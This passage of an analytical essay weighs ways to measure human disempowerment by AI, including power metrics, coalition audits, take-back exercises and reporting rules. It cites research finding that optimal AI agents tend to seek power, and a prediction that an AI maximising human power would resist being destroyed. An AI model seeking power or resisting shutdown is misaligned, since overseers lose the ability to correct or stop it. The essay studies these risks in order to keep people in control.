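Measures based on coalitions work well for boards and agencies with clear rules about who approves what, but less well for one person dealing with a bank, a landlord and an employer. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) offer a more general measure in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and calculate it by averaging how well an agent could do at many possible goals if it chose perfectly. They developed the measure to study AI, and proved that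 in many environments it is optimal for an AI agent to keep its options open under most goals.

The same idea can apply to people. Suppose a woman can get only one job, and an analyst who knows nothing about her tastes gives it a random score between 0 and 1. The score averages 1/2. If she can choose between two such jobs, the better one averages 2/3, and with nine the best averages 9/10. Going from two jobs to one lowers the average by 0.17, while going from nine to eight lowers it by only about 0.01. The measure therefore falls most when she loses her last alternative, which seems right.

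It has two main limitations as a measure of human influence. The standard version assumes perfect choices, though an appendix relaxes this. The result also depends on which goals the analyst includes. For example, if the only goal is to stay in a prison cell, a prisoner in that cell has the maximum measured power. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and prove results that hold for most sets of goals.

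Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, developed a measure meant specifically for people. It has a forerunner in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). Their version estimates how likely a person is to attain each possible goal, given how that person, other people and the AI system actually behave, and counts goals that take longer to reach for less. With the setting they favour, the formula is:

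individual power in bits = log₂ (sum over all goals of chance of attaining it²)

Someone who can choose any one of eight goals and be sure of attaining it has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. If she would succeed only half the time, the sum of her squared chances is 8 × 0.5² = 2, so she has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Because the chances are squared, two certain options give her more power than four that each work half the time.

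Extra options can also reduce power, because people make mistakes. Someone who is 21 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other one has about 1.8 bits of power with five options, 2.5 with twenty and 1.6 with a hundred. The figure is lowest with a hundred because she then usually picks something she didn't want. If we simply counted options, the longest list would rank highest.

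Heitzig and Potham combine people's scores using a formula that strongly penalises inequality. With one setting of the formula, two people with three bits each have a combined power of two bits. If one person's power rises to six bits and the other's falls to zero, their average is still three, but their combined power falls to about zero. The penalty is useful for measuring disempowerment because an average can stay the same while some people lose all their power. Data can't determine how strong the penalty should be, because that is a moral choice.

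The metric was designed as a goal for AI systems, which causes some problems when it is used as an indicator. Help from AI counts as human power even if people couldn't manage without it. Heitzig and Potham predict that an AI system maximising the metric would usually let people pause it but would prevent them from destroying it, because they would permanently lose the help they rely on. An analyst should therefore calculate the score both with and without AI. If a person had four bits before AI, and now has six with it and two without it, AI has given her more power but also made her dependent on it.

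The metric also leaves out most of politics. Heitzig and Potham didn't study people's ability to influence other people's power. A single voter or striker can hardly ever change an outcome, so a score based on individuals would miss much of what elections and unions do. Heitzig and Potham note that a group's collective power could be calculated from the goals its members can attain together. That would bring the measure closer to the coalition model, but the analyst would still have to judge whether the members could organise. For example, a million customers might be able to ruin a company by leaving together, but they have little power over it if none of them expects the others to leave.

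### Control without understanding

Some people object that having control over something isn't power if you don't understand the controls. An example is a remote control for the universe whose buttons have no labels. A simple count of options doesn't account for this. Neither does the standard version of Turner and colleagues' measure, because it assumes that the person always presses the best button. With eight buttons and eight possible outcomes, the score is 8/9 whether or not the buttons have labels.

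Heitzig and Potham's metric handles this case better. Someone pressing unlabelled buttons at random has a one in eight chance of attaining each goal, so the sum in the formula falls from 8 to 8 × (1/8)² = 1/8. But the metric doesn't detect a lack of understanding if people can still get what they ask for. It may not even detect a growing gap between people and AI. Heitzig and Potham point out that an AI system doing research could share all its findings and still gain more power than people, because only the AI could understand some of them. They consider it debatable whether this would be a problem if people's power was also growing.

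A strict version of the objection is too broad, because it would also apply to cars and pension funds, which hardly anyone fully understands. A driver who can't explain the engine still knows where she wants to go, notices a wrong turn and can brake. But a minister who asks an AI system for a fairer tax code may have no similar way to tell whether she got one.

Researchers could test for this kind of understanding by asking officials to predict the effects of two settings of a system before choosing one, then comparing the predictions with what happened. They could also run simulations that sometimes deliver a different result from the one an official asked for, and record whether the official notices. If officials get what they request 95% of the time but notice only a tenth of the substitutions, the 95% figure greatly overstates their control.

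### The data each measure needs

| Measure | Data needed | Where it could work now |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive coalitions | Voting rules, membership, permission lists and approval logs | Boards, public agencies and AI companies |
| Agenda control | Options considered and excluded, and trials with restored options | Organisations that keep AI's drafts |
| Turner and colleagues' measure | A model of the situation and a set of possible goals | Games and simulations |
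| Human power metric | The same, plus a model of how people behave | Small simulations |
| Ability to take decisions back | Exercises without AI | Any organisation that can run one safely |

The coalition measures are the most practical. Few office decisions go to a vote, but approval rules contain the same information as voting rules. If a purchasing agent can spend up to $500 alone and needs a manager's approval above that, the agent is a decisive coalition for small purchases, and the agent and manager together are one for large purchases. An auditor could review all of an organisation's rules and report the share of decisions, weighted by stakes, that AI can settle alone, that people can settle alone, and that need both. This would show what the rules allow, but a manager who approves everything would still count as a full member of the coalition, so the auditor would also need to test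 the reviewers.

The goal-based measures are much further from practical use. They can be calculated exactly only for small models of the world, and nobody can currently produce a credible figure in bits for the population of France. Heitzig and Potham say their metric still needs testing with real people, and they plan a separate paper on estimating it at larger scales.

Researchers could already run a cruder test of the same idea. They could give volunteers a random set of goals, such as correcting an error in a tax record, cancelling a contract or getting a planning decision reconsidered, and count how many the volunteers achieve. Repeating this every year with the same goals would show whether ordinary people could still get institutions to change course. The percentage achieved would be easier to explain than a figure in bits. But the volunteers would have to resemble the population,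 because confident graduates may succeed where most people would give up.

### RAND's agency audits

RAND is developing what Boudreaux calls agency audits, which governments, companies or researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Existing evaluations check, for example, whether a model could help with a cyberattack. Boudreaux wants to track how often people override AI, how much time and space they have to decide, and whether a system handles one task or many. Moon and Boudreaux also want benchmarks that detect when AI reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes or shapes which options people see.

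An audit of the model alone could show only part of its influence on outcomes. Testers could give people the same decisions with and without the model's advice and measure how far their choices shift. They could also check which options the model tends to leave out. But the same model might have a vote in one company and only take minutes in another, so finding out who belongs to the coalitions that can change an outcome also requires auditing each organisation. The rate at which people override the AI is also an ambiguous measure, because it depends on how often the AI is wrong.

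For high-stakes areas such as the military and critical infrastructure, Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions. If the five-member committee has three AI members and raises the number of votes needed from three to four, every decisive coalition again includes a person. The two people can then block anything together, but they can't pass anything without two AI members. This veto helps them stop a reckless new action, but it is less useful when the existing policy is doing the harm, because people then need the power to change it.

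### Whether people could take decisions back

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish people's current influence from the probability that they will keep or recover it. People might leave most decisions to AI for a year and still be able to take them back, while people who make half of all decisions might have no realistic way to recover the other half. AI's share of decisions describes only the present, so an organisation has to measure reversibility separately.

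Boudreaux gives three reasons why a loss of agency could become irreversible. AI systems in control might refuse to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions might cost too much. The first depends on who has the authority to remove AI. An auditor can check whether a group of people could revoke a system's permissions without its cooperation, then have them do it for part of the organisation and time it. Authority that exists only in a policy document may fail this test, for example because the only person with the password has left.

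An exercise without AI can measure the skills. Staff would decide a random sample of cases unaided, and independent experts would check the results. The basic figure is:

take-back capacity = decisions people could make to the usual standard ÷ decisions the organisation has to make

Suppose a benefits agency makes 20,000 decisions a week, nearly all of them through AI. In the exercise, its 40 trained officers make 2,400 decisions a week, of which 2,000 meet the usual standard, so the agency's take-back capacity is 10%. If only 200 of the 20,000 weekly decisions suspend benefits, the officers could take over all of those at once, so the agency should also report capacity for each type of decision.

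Taking back all the decisions would require 400 officers working at the same rate. If recruiting and training the other 360 took nine months, about 700,000 cases would pile up in that time. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and say that restoring it requires keeping expertise, institutional knowledge and the means to deliberate. The exercise should therefore include some new or unusual cases, since officers who can apply the current rules may not know how to write better rules.

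Cost determines whether the agency would ever use this capacity. If a decision costs $30 when an officer makes it and $1 when AI does, returning every decision to officers would raise the weekly bill from $20,000 to $600,000. A government could pay that if it had to, but a company whose rivals kept using AI might go bankrupt. This is the competitive pressure behind the original disempowerment argument. The auditor should therefore report the cost and the time needed along with the capacity. A short exercise with volunteers working late will underestimate the cost and time and overestimate the capacity.

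Capacity may also fall suddenly. MIT researchers have modelled how reliance on AI gives people less reason to learn, which gradually erodes the knowledge a community shares. In their model, modestly accurate AI can benefit society overall, but with very accurate AI the harm from lost knowledge is larger. Shared knowledge in the model also has a tipping point, because it depends on people continuing to learn. This is a theoretical result, and nobody knows where such a threshold would lie in a real profession. If there is one, an agency that ran the exercise only every five years could find a capacity of 10% one time and almost none the next.

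## Choosing indicators that track disempowerment

Few organisations will pay for seeded-error tests, coalition audits and exercises without AI every year, so they need to know which figures are worth collecting. A quick way to test an indicator is to apply it to the firm that sells booking software to dentists. The firm's owners kept control when they handed all the programming to AI, but lost much of that control over the next three years. A good indicator of disempowerment would have stayed level when the firm adopted AI and changed during those three years. AI's share of the code rose at adoption and then stayed level, so it fails this test.

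### Six tests

1. **It moves when people lose influence.** The analyst has to specify which people and what kind of loss. *Human empowerment in an AI society* separates power concentrating in a few hands from a bad equilibrium that nobody wanted, such as nations stuck in an endless arms race. A measure of inequality between people would register the concentration but could miss the arms race.
2. **It stays still when people delegate and keep their influence.** Otherwise it will raise an alarm about every useful tool.
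3. **It reflects stakes.** Ten thousand reminder emails shouldn't hide one eviction.
4. **It has room to move.** Indicators can saturate at the bottom as well as the top. OpenAI's agents produced 130 billion tokens while solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read, by the estimate in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. The share of such output that people read is so close to zero that it can hardly fall.
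5. **It resists gaming.** An organisation shouldn't be able to improve the figure cheaply without giving people more control.
6. **Someone can collect it**, repeatedly and in the same way.

The first two tests correspond to a detector's sensitivity and specificity. An indicator that fails either one may still be useful as background, but it won't measure disempowerment even with better data.

| Indicator | Moves with lost influence | Still if people keep it | Reflects stakes | Room to move | Hard to game | Collectable | Verdict |
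|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User counts and adoption rates | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Show only where AI has arrived |
| Automated share of chats | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Depends on how people make requests, not on whether they can redirect the work |
| AI's share of code | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Near its maximum, whoever directs the work |
| Agent hours per human hour | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | One large project can multiply it |
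| Share of work AI leads | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Best volume figure for AI companies, but subjective |
| Labour's share of income | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tracks one source of leverage, but rents and market power also move it |
| AI's share of GDP | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Falling prices can hide delegation for years |
| Solely automated decisions, by type | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Shows where nobody can step in, until someone adds a nominal reviewer |
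| AI's share of proposed options | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Shows where agenda control is possible, not whether it changed anything |
| Override rate | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | Mixes AI's errors with reviewers' attention |
| Seeded errors stopped | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Best test of review, if the errors are realistic |
| Choices changed by restoring an option | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Best test of shortlists, but misses options nobody thought of |
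| People's place in decisive coalitions | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Records formal power only |
| Take-back capacity | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Best test of reversibility, but can raise false alarms |
| Human power in bits | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Works only in small simulations so far |

These verdicts are judgements, and the ones on stakes assume the organisation breaks its results down by type of decision. Volume figures are mostly easy to collect because companies already log them. The best measures of control require someone to run a test, which costs money and interrupts work.

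### Four hard cases

A compiler is a program that turns the code people write into instructions a processor can run. It makes nearly all the detailed choices about those instructions, so its decision share is close to 100%. Few programmers could make those choices by hand for a large program, so take-back capacity, which measures whether people could do the tool's job, is close to zero. But programmers still control what their programs do, because the language defines what each line means, and they can test the result or switch compilers. Low take-back capacity therefore wrongly suggests disempowerment here. The indicator should cover only the choices people care about, and also how quickly they could replace the tool. The same reasoning doesn't automatically clear a coding agent, which can make choices that users notice. For example, a request to add a login page doesn't specify what happens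 after five wrong passwords, so the agent may decide.

An autopilot flies most of a typical airline flight, but its share of flying time gives little reason to worry because the pilots choose the route with their airline and can switch it off. They also need the skill to fly the aircraft themselves when they take over. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the speed sensors. The crew had full control of a flyable aircraft and stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. Airline pilots have to pass regular simulator checks, in which examiners can deliberately make the automation fail. The results of these checks are a far better indicator of disempowerment than minutes on autopilot, and the checks are a precedent for exercises without AI in other fields.

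Algorithmic trading accounts for more than half of US share trading by most estimates, though the figure depends on the definition. Suppose a pension fund decides to sell $50 million of shares and a program splits the order into 5,000 trades. The program makes every trade, but people decided what to sell and why. Another firm's program might choose what to buy and sell by itself, told only to make money within a risk limit. Both programs' trades count toward the same volume figure, so an analyst should record who chose the asset and who set the aim.

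Automated systems can produce results that nobody chose, even when people set their aims. In May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. US regulators traced the start of the fall to a program that was selling about $4 billion of futures for a fund. The program's pace depended on trading volume, without regard to price. The fall in futures stopped after an automatic five-second pause in trading. The ability of people, or of rules they set, to halt trading in time matters more than the share of trading that is algorithmic.

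The hardest case is a trustee who invests a woman's inheritance better than she would have, and whom she can't dismiss. Her wealth and satisfaction look excellent, but she has lost the ability to change an outcome that matters to her, which is disempowerment by definition. If the trustee became careless, she would find out only after losing money, and could do nothing about it. In practice, courts can usually remove a trustee who breaches their duties, so an auditor would need to check whether she could afford to go to court. Some people would object that as long as the trustee decides well, she has lost nothing worth measuring.

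### Is delegation a loss at all?

Tom Davidson takes a similar position on AI in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues seem to assume that handing decisions to AI is bad. He argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that aligned AI (AI that reliably pursues what people want) could be better in all these respects. Handing over decisions could therefore "increase our effective control of the situation", and refusing could be a grave mistake.

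Suppose a city's engineers prevent flooding in 80% of wet years and an AI system would prevent it in 95%. If residents can still change the system's aims or replace it, they get more of what they want by delegating. Yet every measure of how much is delegated would show a large transfer to AI. Davidson's argument is a strong reason to reject any index that counts delegation as a loss.

Davidson also doubts that all of humanity would lose power together. People would still own capital, AI could invest it for them, and governments could tax any wages that AI earned. He expects power to concentrate among a few owners and officials. He guesses that disempowerment of everyone despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If he is right, indicators should show how control is distributed among people, since an average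 could hide a loss of control by most of them.

His case for waiting is weaker. He argues that because the process is gradual, people will understand it better as it unfolds and can respond then, with AI's help. Mowshowitz replies in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that competition would force people to hand over control even if every AI system followed its instructions. He also distinguishes the moment when harm arrives from an earlier point of no return. In the flood example, the city might dismiss its engineers in year three and discover in year ten that the system was protecting the wrong districts. The residents would see the problem seven years after their best chance to respond. Moon and Boudreaux note that people past such a threshold might lack both the skills and the political standing to reclaim decisions.

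Davidson raises another obstacle when arguing the other side. Companies might not offer truthful AI, because it would make them look bad and customers might prefer flattery, so nobody would get the warning. He found this argument more convincing than he had expected, but still didn't consider it a major threat.

The dispute is partly about values, because some people would object to the perfect trustee and others wouldn't. But much of it depends on whether people could tell if the AI stopped serving them and could replace it in time, which an organisation can test. It also depends on whom the AI is aligned with, because an AI that served a tax office perfectly could still leave taxpayers with less say.

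### What AI company leaders disagree about

The dispute among AI executives in November 2026 raised similar issues. Mills reported that supporters of handing over authority point to self-driving cars. They argue that it makes sense for people to drive far less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. This is a good argument for delegating driving, but passengers still choose where to go, and the public can still change the speed limit or ban the cars. The argument doesn't justify delegating those choices too.

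According to Mills, Amodei said in February that people should turn decisions over to AI when lives or safety depend on them, though society would need time to adapt. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. In his November response, which Castro describes, he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and said that efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. On that view, the woman should be able to dismiss her trustee even if his successor would do a worse job.

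Amodei's rivals say much the same. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written with its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, goes further in one respect by calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning that hadn't substantially changed what they build.

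Others doubt that these statements describe what will happen. OpenAI's Dean Ball told a Harvard audience that the industry has a "silent consensus" that AI will take over as the driving force in society. He said people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a big AI lab who didn't want that outcome but saw no other option.

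*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that one can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Amodei's public position as consistent, but argues that no AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence.

Public statements can't settle this, but companies could make theirs easier to check. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions as AI does more of its research, but as of November the company hadn't said which ones. If each company listed the decisions that require human approval and reported how often its executives caught flawed proposals planted among them, outsiders could compare its practice with its promises.

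### The optimism of heavy delegators

People who delegate a lot seem happy with it, which is another reason to doubt that delegation is a loss. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) asked users how they expected AI to affect six aspects of their work over the next year, including pay, meaning and autonomy. People who automated a larger share of their Claude sessions were more optimistic about all six. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for how long people had used Claude, a rough proxy for enthusiasm, but they couldn't rule out that optimists simply delegate more.

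This is evidence against the idea that delegating work usually feels like losing control. But the result may depend on how researchers define a heavy user. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that people who reported the largest speed-ups from AI were more worried about losing jobs to it. A person can get a large speed-up without handing over whole tasks, so both findings can be true.

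Respondents' optimism also doesn't measure what happens to other people. In the June survey, 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, while over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing theirs. The survey excluded people with fewer than five sessions in the period, and it couldn't reach graduates who went unhired because senior employees now delegate to Claude.

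Optimism also doesn't show that people who delegate could change course, since the woman with the excellent trustee would be optimistic too. A better survey would ask people whether they could finish this month's work without AI and whether they could refuse to use it, then have a random sample try a day's work without it.

### Pairing volume with control

The public website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of AI's influence over the economy, culture and society. Such a dashboard would be much more informative if it paired each measure of AI's role with a measure of people's control. Five pairs would cover most of what matters.

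| How much AI does | What people can still do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| AI's decision share, by type and stakes | Stop seeded errors before they do harm | AI decides more and people stop fewer errors |
| Share of options AI proposed | Choose a good option that AI left out | Restoring options changes more of the choices |
| Share of work AI leads | Take back the most serious decisions or replace the supplier | Capacity falls or replacement takes longer |
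| Decisions AI may settle alone | Change the AI's instructions in a live trial | Changes take longer or have no effect |
| Labour's share of income | Get institutions to act on a random set of requests | Both fall |

Suppose two city housing offices use AI to allocate homes, schedule repairs and decide on evictions. A city official compares their figures.

| | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|
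| AI's decision share, weighted by stakes | 90% | 90% |
| Share of options AI proposed | 95% | 95% |
| Override rate | 2% | 5% |
| Seeded errors stopped | 80% | 5% |
| Choices changed by restoring an option | 3% | 20% |
| Evictions staff could decide unaided | 100% | 15% |
| Time needed to replace the AI supplier | 3 weeks | Over a year |

Staff in the south office override AI more often, but their review is no better than chance at catching errors. A manager told them to reject one output in twenty, and they choose which ones at random, so they reject 5% of errors and 5% of correct outputs. AI's shortlists also often leave out the option they would have chosen, and they couldn't reverse most evictions if the system failed. The official might still prefer the south office based on the first three rows alone.

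The north office has delegated just as much and kept control. Its override rate is low because the AI system makes few mistakes, and staff catch most of those. The official should be alarmed by the 90% in the south office but not in the north. These figures only measure the power of the city and its staff, though. Tenants in the north might still be unable to get a wrong decision changed, so the official should also have volunteers try to get one changed.

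### What spoils a series

Changes in method can produce a trend where none exists. Anthropic's June edition replaced seven-day samples with continuous sampling and added a new classifier. Continuous sampling should help, because the share of personal conversations rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, so a week with a public holiday could be misleading. But the switch also makes the new figures harder to compare with the old ones.

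The remedy is to measure at least one period with both the older and newer models, as Anthropic did for August 2025, when the older model gave an automation share of 45% and the newer one 49%. If the newer model had then given 47% for the following period, comparing that with the older model's 45% would have suggested that automation rose by two percentage points, when the newer model's own figures showed a fall of two points from 49%.

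Organisations can also add reviewers who change nothing. At the benefits agency, nobody could have changed 920,000 of the million decisions made each year. If a clerk approved each of these in 1.2 seconds, the pace of Cigna's doctors, the work would take about 307 hours, or roughly eight weeks. The agency could then report that a person had approved every decision. A seeded-error test would show that the clerk wasn't catching mistakes, provided that the agency didn't choose the errors itself.

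Human review may also become a formality without anyone intending it. Mowshowitz asks what use human oversight is if the overseers know they can't make good decisions and will probably lose their jobs for arguing with the AI. The number of reviewers would stay the same while their influence disappeared.

Voluntary disclosure creates a different bias. AI companies report on delegation sporadically, and each uses its own measures, as *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* points out. A company can therefore stop publishing a figure once it becomes embarrassing. Companies should commit in advance to definitions and publication dates, and readers should treat a missing figure as a warning.

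Finally, an average can hide heavy delegation in one critical area. If AI makes 5% of the decisions in each of nineteen public services and all of the decisions in running the electricity grid, the average across the twenty is just under 10%. The government should publish the highest figure next to the average and name the service. Weighting services by their stakes helps only if the weights reflect how much the other services depend on electricity.

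### Who could require reporting

Different public bodies already have access to much of the data held outside AI companies. National audit offices can examine public agencies, as Sweden's did, and financial regulators can question banks and trading firms. Legislators with security clearance could ask for military figures, and statistical agencies could add questions to their business surveys. Someone also has to check what organisations submit, even when the law requires them to report. The EU's content moderation database has billions of compulsory entries, many with labels that conflict with the platforms' own reports.

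AI companies already have some reporting duties. California and New York law require safety documents from frontier AI developers, and companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have committed to sharing model reports with the EU's AI Office. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* also describes three bills in the US Congress:

- The FRONTIER Act would require developers to have frontier AI frameworks, which are safety plans for their most advanced models, and would give the secretary of commerce emergency powers.
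- The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would give emergency powers to the secretary of homeland security.
- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would have an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy recommend ways to contain dangerous systems and plan for emergencies.

Apollo finds that existing and proposed rules mostly don't require companies to give specific information about how much of their AI research and decision-making they have delegated to AI. A company could publish a required safety framework without revealing how many planted errors its reviewers miss. Officials would also find it harder to use emergency powers well if they didn't know which parts of a company were run by AI.

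Apollo wants a federal standards body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to write a reporting standard quickly. Companies could then report their figures confidentially to the government or include them in documents they already have to publish, and independent assessors would check the figures. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended mandatory reporting of automation levels like those Anthropic publishes. That would produce a comparable measure of the volume of automation, but legislators would still need to require a test of whether people can reject what AI proposes.
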